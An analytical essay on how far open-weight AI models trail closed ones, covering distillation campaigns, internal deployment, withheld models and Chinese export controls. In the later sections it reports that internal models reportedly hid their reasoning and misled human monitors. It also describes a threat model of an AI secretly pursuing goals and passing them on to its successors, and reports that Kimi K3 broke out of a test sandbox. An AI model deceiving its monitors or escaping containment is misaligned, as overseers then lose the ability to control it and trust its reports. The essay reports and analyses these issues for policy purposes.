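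In the first era, models answered questions and wrote short programs. Meta's Llama 2-70B scored 39.9 on Cloutier and colleagues' combined scale, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and no open-weight model closed that gap until July 2024. The second era began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, which worked through problems at length before answering. An updated DeepSeek-R1 caught up after 8.5 months. The researchers date the third era, that of agents, from Claude Opus 4.5. Kimi K2.6 passed it after 4.8 months.

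The conclusion that the time to catch up halves with each era rests on only three cases, and the last depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. Measured from GPT-5.2, the time to catch up fell by less than a third.

In their account, an era starts when a closed laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead. Others then work out what it did, partly by distillation. The average lag combines this jump with the quieter months that follow. If a model able to run research projects depends on a new method, open-weight developers might need longer than the average to match it, perhaps five to eight months, as in the last two eras. If the ability grows gradually out of today's coding agents, the average lag is a better guide.

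In the SemiAnalysis comparison, Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the combined scale, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable 5 for daily work. They attributed this partly to the software around Claude and partly to benchmarks being an imperfect measure of real work.

All these lags start when a closed model is released to the public, but its developer may already have been using it for months. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic finished training Claude Mythos about 114 days before it released Fable 5, assuming that training ended in mid-February. Adding that delay to a six-month lag would mean that comparable weights came out almost ten months after the closed model finished training.

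### The best guide to research capability

The most useful measure would be the lag on long tasks that developers could not have trained their models for. A high rank in front-end coding or school mathematics is poor evidence of how well a model does such tasks. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, the two open-weight models and the three closed ones all scored between 97% and 100%, too close to the maximum to reveal a gap.

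Of the measures that researchers update regularly, METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring automated-research capability. It rates models on a scale of working time, which is easy to relate to research because a task of a few hours is part of an experiment and one of several weeks might be a project. Its weakness here is that the 4.4-month lag is Mozilla's own calculation. AISI's simulated networks and CAISI's PortBench are useful checks because they also demand sustained work. GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind on the networks. CAISI doesn't convert PortBench scores into months, but GLM-5.2 scored well below Opus 4.6, which was four months old.

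Four to seven months after public release is therefore a reasonable estimate for the assigned tasks that OpenAI expects of its research intern, and the upper half of that range seems more likely. One result suggests a shorter lag. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that GLM-5.2 led every model, including closed ones, on PostTrainBench, the test of improving a small language model. That task is much closer to AI research than hacking or rewriting software is, but this is a single test, and a program scores it.

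No one has published an estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones on whole research projects. Measuring that lag would mean repeating the trial by Kirgis and colleagues with open-weight agents as new models are released. Even then, the lag can't be measured until closed models succeed in such trials.

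## What a lag of a few months is worth when progress speeds up

A lag of four months can mean a small difference in ability or an enormous one, depending on how fast the leader is improving. Suppose ability doubles every *d* months and the best open-weight model is *L* months behind. The leader has doubled its ability L/d times in those months, so

leader's ability ÷ follower's ability = 2^(L/d).

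A four-month lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 2 if ability doubles every four months, 4 if every two months, and 16 if every month, since halving the doubling time squares the lead.

The formula requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful, such as METR's time horizon. If the open-weight model succeeds on half of 40-hour projects, a 16-fold lead means the closed model succeeds on half of 640-hour projects, which are about four months of full-time work. This does not mean the closed model makes 16 times as many discoveries. The formula also assumes a steady pace. If the pace is changing, the lead depends on how many times the leading model's capability doubled on that scale in the last L months.

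The most important assumption is that the lag stays constant, meaning that the follower repeats everything the leader did, including any acceleration, L months later. Suppose a closed laboratory's models have been doubling in ability every four months. In January they take over most of the research, and the doubling time falls to one month. The best open-weight model starts four months, or one doubling, behind. The table shows where it stands a year later.

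| What the open-weight developer does | Lag after a year | Leader ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up to monthly doublings in January too | 1 month | 2 |
| Speeds up to monthly doublings four months later | 4 months | 16 |
| Speeds up in January, but only to a doubling every two months | 7 months | 128 |
| Continues to double every four months | 10 months | 1,024 |

The lag is constant only in the second row. In the first, the follower's lag shrinks by three months, but the gap in ability does not narrow. In the last, the follower keeps improving at its earlier pace but ends up ten months behind.

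### How fast progress could become

At the doubled pace that METR estimated in October, a four-month lag contains as much progress as an eight-month lag used to.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, considers what happens once AI has fully automated AI research and keeps improving algorithms and data without extra chips. It estimates about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at the recent rate would then take less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would.

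If three years of progress took one year, a four-month lag would equal a year of progress at the recent rate. If ability doubles every four months at that rate, the leader would be three doublings ahead, or eight times as capable. If ten years of progress took one year, the same lag would equal ten doublings, or a lead of about a thousand times.

These probabilities come from a model with uncertain inputs, including how far software can improve before it reaches a limit. The author estimated this by interviewing people about how far AI could exceed the human brain's efficiency, and had others review the results. Replying to a reader, the author agreed that the range should have been much wider, which would make very dramatic accelerations more likely. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also keep progress well below these speeds.

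### Would followers still matter?

In the discussion under Dickson's *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models*, Kokotajlo argued that a one-year lag during an intelligence explosion "is so long that it means irrelevance". A four-month lag would mean the same only if progress were three times as fast as he assumed.

Dickson gave mirror life as one example of the danger. These organisms, built from mirror-image molecules, might destroy the biosphere. Kokotajlo replied that by the time an open-weight model could help someone make them, superintelligent systems would know how to stop the organisms or limit the damage. He also thought that the leader in an all-out race would strike first at any rival that posed a real threat, though he expected that few rivals would pose one.

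Dickson asked how an AI that escapes human control could be terrifying in 2027 and not worth mentioning a year later. By then some people would run models of the same ability with few safeguards, and others would deliberately hand over control. A model that can help design a dangerous virus can still do so after someone builds a better one.

The two were partly talking about different kinds of risk. Kokotajlo's argument is strong for contests, such as hacking a well-defended network or competing for customers, where the outcome depends on the follower's ability compared with the leader's. But some abilities become dangerous or useful once a model passes a fixed level. If the leader passes that level in January and the lag is four months, holders of the open-weight model pass it in May, whether the leader is by then twice or a thousand times as able. The leader still has only four months to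 prepare, although faster progress gives it better tools for doing so.

A lot depends on whether the leader can turn a large lead in software into working defences within a few months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that it could not do so in biology. He wrote in July 2026 that capable models might help people quickly weaponise pandemic-level viruses with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Better AI could speed up vaccine design, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute the vaccine. The surveillance that Kokotajlo counts on would require giving the leader's systems access to intelligence data and wide powers to use it, which many people would consider dangerous in itself.

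The number of people who want to cause such harm matters too. Kokotajlo said he would be a lot more concerned if someone showed him ten groups that wanted to build a "super virus" and lacked only the expertise an AI could supply.

AI research belongs to both categories. Holders of a downloaded model would be unlikely to overtake a leader that is 16 times ahead and still accelerating. They could still build a system more dangerous than the one they downloaded, and might do so after the leading laboratories had agreed not to. The claim that these holders would be irrelevant is therefore a good response to the fear that they would win a race, but a weaker response to the fear that they would build something an agreement was meant to prevent. It is weaker still if the leader slows down, because, as Dickson pointed out, a slowdown would lengthen the wait for the superintelligent systems that are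 supposed to police everyone else.

### What could change the lag

Once an open-weight developer has its own research-capable model, it can use that model to speed up its work. If it starts doing so four months after the leader and gets an equal boost, the lag stays at four months. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, predicts a larger boost for developers with more chips, because they can run more experiments. On this view, a Chinese developer with fewer chips would be in one of the last two rows of the table.

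Published methods help followers keep up. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that open models would fall much further behind because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. There is little evidence of this so far in the measured lags of four to seven months. Followers can sometimes reconstruct a secret method once they know that it works. A commenter on Dickson's essay recalled that developers copied "reasoning", the method behind OpenAI's o1-preview, within a few months. In one case, $4,500 of extra training made a very small model competitive with the leading ones at high-school mathematics, though the commenter called it "hilariously awful" at everything else. Matching a model that can do research is much harder than imitating one cheaply in a single subject.

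Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them, including which expensive experiments failed. Some transfers are criminal. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. As AI does more of the research, it may produce more results than any departing employee could remember, so this channel may become less useful.

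Followers can also use the leader's model as a research assistant while they build their own. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of using Claude to develop its training infrastructure and study model architectures. A follower with such access gets some of the leader's acceleration almost at once, as in the first row of the table. It gets less if the leader sells a weaker model than the one its own staff use.

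### How distillation transfers ability

The channel that has caused the most dispute is distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A developer that wants to distil a competitor's model would typically go through these steps:

1. It writes or generates a large number of tasks in the areas where it wants to improve, such as programming or the use of software tools.
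2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them.
3. It discards bad examples. For code, it can run each answer and keep only those that pass the tests.
4. It trains the student to predict the teacher's text piece by piece. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 10%, training adjusts the weights to raise that figure. Over many examples the student learns to approach similar tasks in a similar way.
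5. It lets the student attempt new tasks and trains it to repeat what worked. The teacher can help again here by grading the attempts.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes several of these steps. According to the company, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers and to grade work against set criteria. The reasoning is valuable because a final answer alone shows little about how to solve the next problem.

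In distillation, the student model learns only from the teacher's responses to the questions it was asked, not from its weights, so the student may do much worse on unfamiliar work. This could be one reason why open-weight models do better on public tests than on unpublished ones, but nobody has shown that distillation causes the difference. The student's developer also does not learn how the teacher's developer achieved its results, which it needs to know to make the next advance itself.

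Anthropic says safeguards are also unlikely to carry over. A student model trained on Claude's answers to programming questions gets no examples of Claude refusing to help with a weapon, and the filters on Anthropic's servers aren't part of those answers.

Amodei says distillation can bring Chinese developers "within a few months" of American ones, but cannot give them equal or superior abilities. That limit is less strict for tasks that a program can check, because the student can find solutions that the teacher never produced. But distillation always involves a delay, because the developer has to wait for access to the teacher, collect its answers, and train and release the student. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of one distillation campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train its student after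 that. If ability were doubling every month, the teacher's successor could be several doublings ahead by the time the student was ready.

### The accusations of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies used resellers who spread the requests over large networks of accounts. When Anthropic blocked one account, another replaced it.

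In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign to extract Claude's capabilities. It counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, Reuters). By September, it had named seven Chinese developers and given much higher figures, Infobae reported.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
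|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, June to July |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so they can't be added together.

Anthropic also described new methods. It said Alibaba attached a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude reveal its reasoning, then used the results to train its Qwen models. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* adds that SenseTime, another Chinese company, allegedly bought Claude transcripts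 from data vendors. Blocking accounts would not stop a developer from using transcripts others had already collected.

Few direct answers from the accused companies are on record. None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". The Chinese embassy in Washington dismissed a similar White House claim as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate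 industrial-scale campaigns*.

Tian is right that distillation is common, but this doesn't answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, because open-weight models compete with the closed ones it sells. Quartz reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, suggested the company was using safety concerns to protect its business, which Amodei denied.

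Anthropic attributed the February campaigns using internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence. The US government has since supported the general accusation. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies, including the four in the table. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies consider distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop models. The agencies may have relied partly on information from the American developers, and the US government is a party to the rivalry.

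### How many months distillation saves

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a student model improved, because an exchange may be a single question or part of a long programming session, and the developer may discard much of what it collects. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not quantify the role of distillation in China's AI sector.

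In May, Anthropic said that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. It forecast that the lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States stopped distillation and closed the loopholes through which Chinese developers obtain American chips, two policies Anthropic wants. If the lead is six months now, this would add 6 to 18 months. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase would come from stopping distillation alone, and separating the two effects would be difficult because distilling a model on this scale also takes chips.

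A direct estimate would require training two copies of the same model, one with the teacher's answers and one without, and comparing the results with the release dates of older closed models. The accused developers are best placed to do this but have little reason to publish the estimate.

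## Keeping the strongest models inside the company

Developers can block accounts they suspect of distillation, but keeping a model in-house is the surest protection, because competitors cannot train on a model they cannot query. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the testing organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. A model still in training does not count, because an internally deployed model does real work for the organisation. Companies can also restrict access to a model without keeping it entirely in-house.

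| Arrangement | Who can use the model | What competitors can train on |
|---|---|---|
| Internal-only deployment | The developer's staff and its other AI systems | Nothing |
| Delayed release | Staff first, the public some months later | Nothing until the release |
| Release to selected customers | Staff and approved outsiders | Only what an approved user passes on |
| Release with some abilities blocked | Everyone, except for the blocked uses | Answers outside the blocked areas |

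Outsiders can mistake a delayed release for a decision never to release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and kept Voice Engine, which imitates a speaker's voice, in-house for more than a year. Anthropic offered the first version of Claude only to users it had approved, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, and released the second to everyone.

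A company that blocks some abilities for customers may leave them on for its staff. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) note that developers often do their own research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. The company can then keep a lead in the blocked field even while it sells the model to the public.

### How secrecy could lengthen the lead

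If the leading lab keeps its newest model in-house, competitors can still distil from its last public model, but the lab has already replaced that model internally.

Keeping a model inside the company also denies other developers proof that its approach works, which would help them decide which expensive experiments to run. If OpenAI had kept o1-preview to itself, the developers who soon copied its reasoning method would have had to invest in the idea without knowing that anyone had made it work.

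Open-weight developers may not know that they are behind, or by how much. A developer that believes it trails by four months may spend less on catching up than one that knows it trails by a year. Stix and colleagues cite a comparison with wartime codebreaking, which changed outcomes because so few people knew about it.

Meanwhile, the leader keeps using the model for research. Stix and colleagues start with an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given performance to a third each year. They suppose that an internal model raises this yearly gain from 3-fold to 9-fold. Since 9^(1/2) = 3, the company then makes as much progress in six months as a competitor at the old pace makes in a year. The ninefold figure is an assumption, but it means a doubling of pace, roughly what METR estimated for Anthropic's capabilities in October 2026.

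Stix and colleagues expect companies to be increasingly tempted to withhold their models. If a model could take a company from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions, the company might gain far more from using the model than from selling access to it. The company Safe Superintelligence already says its only product will be a safe superintelligence, which implies that it would never release earlier models to the public.

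### A measured lag of four months and a true lag of nine

Suppose a closed laboratory starts using a model for research in January and releases it in June. An equally capable open-weight model appears in October. Published comparisons count from June and give a lag of four months, but the laboratory has had the ability since January:

true lag = months of internal use + measured lag = 5 + 4 = 9 months.

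If ability doubles every four months and the laboratory holds each new model back for five months, its best public model in October is twice as capable as the open-weight one, and the model its own researchers use is about 4.8 times as capable as the open-weight one (2^(9/4)). A five-month delay is plausible, since GPT-4's was six months and Cloutier and colleagues estimated that 114 days passed between the end of training for Claude Mythos and the release of Fable 5.

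Holding a model back doesn't always add to the true lag. Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in June. If the open-weight developer needs to distil from the released model, it can't start until June, and each month of secrecy delays it by a month. But if it works independently and finishes in October, the true lag is nine months regardless of when the laboratory releases its model. The measured lag, which is counted from release, is four months, though it would have been nine if the laboratory had released the model in January. If the laboratory waited until November, the open-weight model would come out first and appear to lead the field.

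If closed laboratories start releasing models later, the measured lag could shrink even though open-weight developers are no faster than before. Estimates by people who can see unreleased models are therefore useful, although they are hard to check. Dario Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The upper end of that range is well above the four to seven months estimated from public tests, and some of the difference may come from models that have not been released.

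### Why a hidden lead is hard to keep

A laboratory gains little by keeping a model private if another laboratory releases an equally good one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei describes the leading American companies as rarely more than a few months apart. If the second-placed laboratory is two months behind and releases its model at once, open-weight developers can distil from that model. The leader has then delayed their access to a model of that quality by only two months, however long it keeps its own private. To delay them longer, the leader would have to be far ahead of every other laboratory, or several laboratories would have to withhold their models together.

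Withholding a model also costs money. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" to Anthropic's internal and commercial launches, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Customers may leave for a rival that keeps releasing models, and their payments help buy the chips the company uses for research. Anthropic has also had public shareholders since 19 November. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei published his essay, according to ABC News, so shareholders did not obviously punish it for holding back, but one day's price can move for many reasons.

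Secrets can also leak through staff, who know what the unreleased model can do and often how the company built it. Some change employers, and others talk to journalists. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report in Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources. The report is about safety, but competitors could also learn from it that the unreleased models are reportedly far more capable than the public ones, according to the summary in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

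Theft could end the lead in a day, because a thief would get the model itself rather than the imitation that distillation yields. There is also more reason to steal a model that nobody can buy. Stix and colleagues list foreign governments, terrorist groups and competitors among the possible thieves. To make theft harder, Anthropic has set up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Readers cannot tell from that number how many of the issues could have led an intruder to the weights. Amodei said the number was representative of what AI tools were finding across the industry, so other laboratories probably have similar weaknesses.

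If the thief kept the weights private, the leader would face one new rival rather than thousands of new holders.

### The models withheld in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The company said it did this because the model could find and exploit software flaws, which defenders needed time to repair. Because selected customers had access, outsiders knew that the model existed and roughly what it could do.

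OpenAI went further and halted the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Inc. Russia reports that on 18 November OpenAI called the decision a delay and said its developers needed more time to bring the model up to internal safety standards.

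Other unreleased models have become known through their results. A mathematician at Anthropic, helped by an unreleased version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. OpenAI used an unreleased model to help find proofs for hundreds of other problems. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, which relays these claims from Axios, gives no specific reason why the companies kept the models in-house. OpenAI said only that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Competitors can distil almost nothing from a published proof, but it shows what is now possible.

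Anthropic's cryptography work shows how hard it is to keep even a result quiet. Researchers heard about the finding after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and people speculated for days that AI companies were hiding a way to break modern cryptography. On 30 November, Anthropic published the finding, a theoretical attack on lattice-based encryption, which cryptographers had expected to withstand quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe. Anthropic said it did the work to evaluate its models and make cryptography harder to attack, and that it had shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government. NPR does not say which model Anthropic used.

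On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. He said this was because its systems for detecting and preventing misuse were not yet good enough, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. The pause does not cover everything Anthropic makes, and the company had kept updating its Mythos and Fable models in the preceding months.

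None of these explanations mentions a longer lead over competitors, but a company might not admit to that motive, so its behaviour is better evidence. A laboratory that mainly wanted to pull ahead would stop selling its best model and use it internally as much as possible. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic instead delayed both the full internal deployment of a frontier model and the training of the next one. OpenAI temporarily stopped training some systems. These steps slow the companies' own research, which fits the safety explanation better than the competitive one.

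Anthropic does care about its lead in other contexts. It redacted evidence from METR's review because the evidence could help other developers move faster, and it plans to move more of its research into secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. Withholding a model denies competitors access to it, whatever the motive.

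### Less scrutiny and more concentrated power

Apollo's report objects that a company could make its most consequential decisions about AI where nobody else can see them. When a model is on sale, users report faults, researchers test it and journalists write about it. An internal model gets none of this attention, although it may have fewer safeguards, and more access to the company's code and computers than any customer would give it to their own.

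Stix and colleagues focus on two dangers. One is that a model used to automate research secretly pursues goals of its own and passes them on to its successors before anyone notices. The other is that the company gains enough economic or political power to disrupt democratic institutions. In both cases governments would have little time to react, because the public would learn of the new abilities only at release or after an accident, which would be five months late in the example above.

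The 2025 report acknowledged that it was largely speculative. There is now some evidence for the first danger. According to the sources in Mills's report, some internal models hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and tests had shown that the models were difficult or at times impossible to control. Outsiders can't check these accounts. But according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, Anthropic's spokesperson conceded the general point, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

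Selling access to the model would only partly answer the objection. Customers can test the product they buy, but only someone with access inside the company can see what an unrestricted version does in its research. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for hidden goals before internal use, limit which employees can use them, set up oversight boards, and share information about capabilities and safeguards with government agencies. Amodei has proposed a law that would place independent evaluators inside AI companies with employee-level access and let regulators block internal deployment as well as release.

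METR's October review of Anthropic gave the public an estimate of how fast an AI company's research was accelerating, which no outsider could have made from released models. But METR had access at Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic decided what the public could read.

Evaluators and regulators can keep what they learn confidential, so a company can accept scrutiny without giving up its lead over competitors. Because scrutiny leaves that lead intact, it does much less to address the concentration of power, though an evaluator can still warn a government that one company is far ahead.

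### What the law requires for internal use

Kwon and Casper examined American and European rules as of January 2026. The main laws cover internal use, but regulators depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them.

| Law | Duties that cover internal use | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Confidential quarterly summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days; protection for some whistleblowers | No independent check on the summaries |
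| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | Similar quarterly summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of large developers | No independent check, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Risk assessment throughout a model's life; reports of serious incidents | Detailed model reports fall due only when a company puts a model on the market |

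Both American states require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines the word. A model can move gradually from experiments into daily work, and the developer has to judge when its use has become extensive.

How the EU's AI Act applies to internal models depends on interpretation. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use", which would seem to include a model that a laboratory runs for its own staff. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up the development of commercial models should not qualify. They also describe key boundaries of the Act as untested.

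If SB 53 covered the laboratory in the example, the company would have to send California at least one quarterly summary during the five months of internal use. The state would learn how the company rated the risk but would not receive the underlying test data. The public would get no transparency report until June, because the company has to publish one only when it offers the model to others.

No comparable federal law existed when Kwon and Casper wrote. A bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. It would also bar developers that don't comply from deploying their models, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that didn't comply could therefore keep using its model internally without breaking that ban.

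## Whether Chinese developers would keep releasing weights

The scenario requires a developer close behind the closed labs to release its weights, and for most of 2026 that meant a Chinese company. In mid-2026, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* said that Chinese labs provided practically all up-to-date open models. So far, these labs have released models that help people write code and do office work. A model that could do most of the work of building its successor would be worth much more to a company that kept it private, so the current reasons for releasing weights may not apply to it.

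### Kimi K3 and the shortage of chips

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. It still planned to release the weights for free by 27 July. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that this made commercial sense because companies that had already paid for data centres could use the weights to serve the customers Moonshot was turning away, while Moonshot kept selling its own subscriptions. Moonshot published the weights as planned, along with software for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

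Moonshot can also earn money from companies that host its models. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the licence for the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, requires a company that offers the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Research capability would both strengthen and weaken this motive. A developer short of chips would want more of them for its own research, leaving fewer to serve customers, so it would have a stronger reason to let other companies serve them. But those companies could also use the model for research on their own chips. An agreement with Alibaba gives Moonshot about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a large part of the computing power behind Kimi, according to UDN's *彭博：美擬豁免開放權重AI模型安全測試 陸企大模型也適用*. A company with 200,000 similar chips could run ten times as many copies of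 Moonshot's model as Moonshot could on those 20,000.

The leading American labs would gain little from this, since they would already have better models. Moonshot would have more to fear from companies with plenty of chips and weaker models, including its competitors in China.

### Foreign developers, staff and prices

Publishing weights also wins over developers abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says it has earned Chinese companies trust and worldwide adoption, at the cost of revenue. In *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models*, a 2025 *Financial Times* commentary, Yoon argued that outsiders then improve the models at their own expense, but warned that foreign companies could refine them and outcompete the developers who gave them away.

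Free help from outsiders matters less to a company that can put thousands of copies of its own model to work on the same problems. The company would still want foreign users, but it could keep many of them by releasing only its second-best model. OpenAI and Google already do something similar, publishing open-weight models and reserving their most capable models for paid services.

There is less evidence on recruitment. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that engineers take pride in seeing others follow their work, and that openness attracts them to a company. A lab whose model did most of the research would need fewer engineers but would compete harder for the few who can tell a good experiment from a bad one, though some of them might object to releasing such a model.

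Free weights also put pressure on competitors' prices. Yoon asked why anyone would pay for a closed model if an equally capable one cost nothing. The Straits Times reported in *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* that Kimi K3 shook investors' confidence that the American lead would last and raised doubts about spending on data centres. Chinese developers would keep a strong motive to undercut the leading laboratories for as long as those laboratories paid for their chips by selling access to their models. The motive would weaken if the laboratories came to profit mainly from using their best models internally, as Stix and colleagues expect, because a free alternative does not reduce that profit.

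Most of the commercial motives for releasing the weights of a company's newest model fade as models approach automated-research capability. The motives remain fairly strong for a model the company has already replaced, so a developer might delay publication rather than end it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about 12 days after offering the model as a service. It had launched K3 about 100 days before K3.1 Pro. If it published each model's weights only once the next model was ready, outsiders would get them roughly three months later than they do now.

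### What Beijing has said and required

The Chinese government publicly favours openness. At the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, President Xi Jinping called for "open source, collaboration and sharing". Transpacifica points out that Beijing has always had the power to limit open releases, and infers that officials have not been worried enough about the security risks to use it.

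Official support for open release could weaken as Chinese models improve. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing gives companies more freedom when it feels technologically behind and reasserts control when it feels strong. If the pattern holds, that support would be least reliable when Chinese models became able to do research. The paper adds that China's weak economy now gives Beijing a reason to leave companies more freedom, which makes its next move harder to predict.

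Reuters reported in mid-2026 that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October the ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. A licence would be necessary for a large model's weights and other core technology if the model met any one of these tests:

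- its training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the world's top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model was thought to have met the first test, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of the amount it requires. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had passed 2 trillion parameters. More will follow, since Alibaba announced in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). None of the tests measures the ability to do AI research, but a model with that ability would almost certainly make a top-ten list.

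For models that need a licence, the proposed treatment depends on how foreigners get access, according to the Ministry of Commerce's answers to journalists.

| How a covered model reaches foreign users | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Through the developer's app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| As weights that are already public | Outside the controls |
| As newly published weights | Automatic licence |
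| On the developer's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installed on other servers abroad | Export licence |

A spokesperson for the ministry said that the automatic licences were meant to support open-source development and would let exports go ahead on registration, according to Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the licences would be little more than paperwork or a new way to control open release. They could be both, since a ministry that approves every release today would have a procedure for refusing one later. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, takes the draft to mean that Beijing is letting the models out for now while making clear that it can stop them.

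The draft would also ban some exports outright, and an automatic licence would not help a model in that category. According to Colville's summary, the ban covers AI with high success rates at producing malicious code, escaping from sandboxes (closed test environments) and copying itself. A model that programs well enough to do AI research might be good at all of these. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Kimi K3 has already broken out of a test environment belonging to the UK's AI Security Institute.

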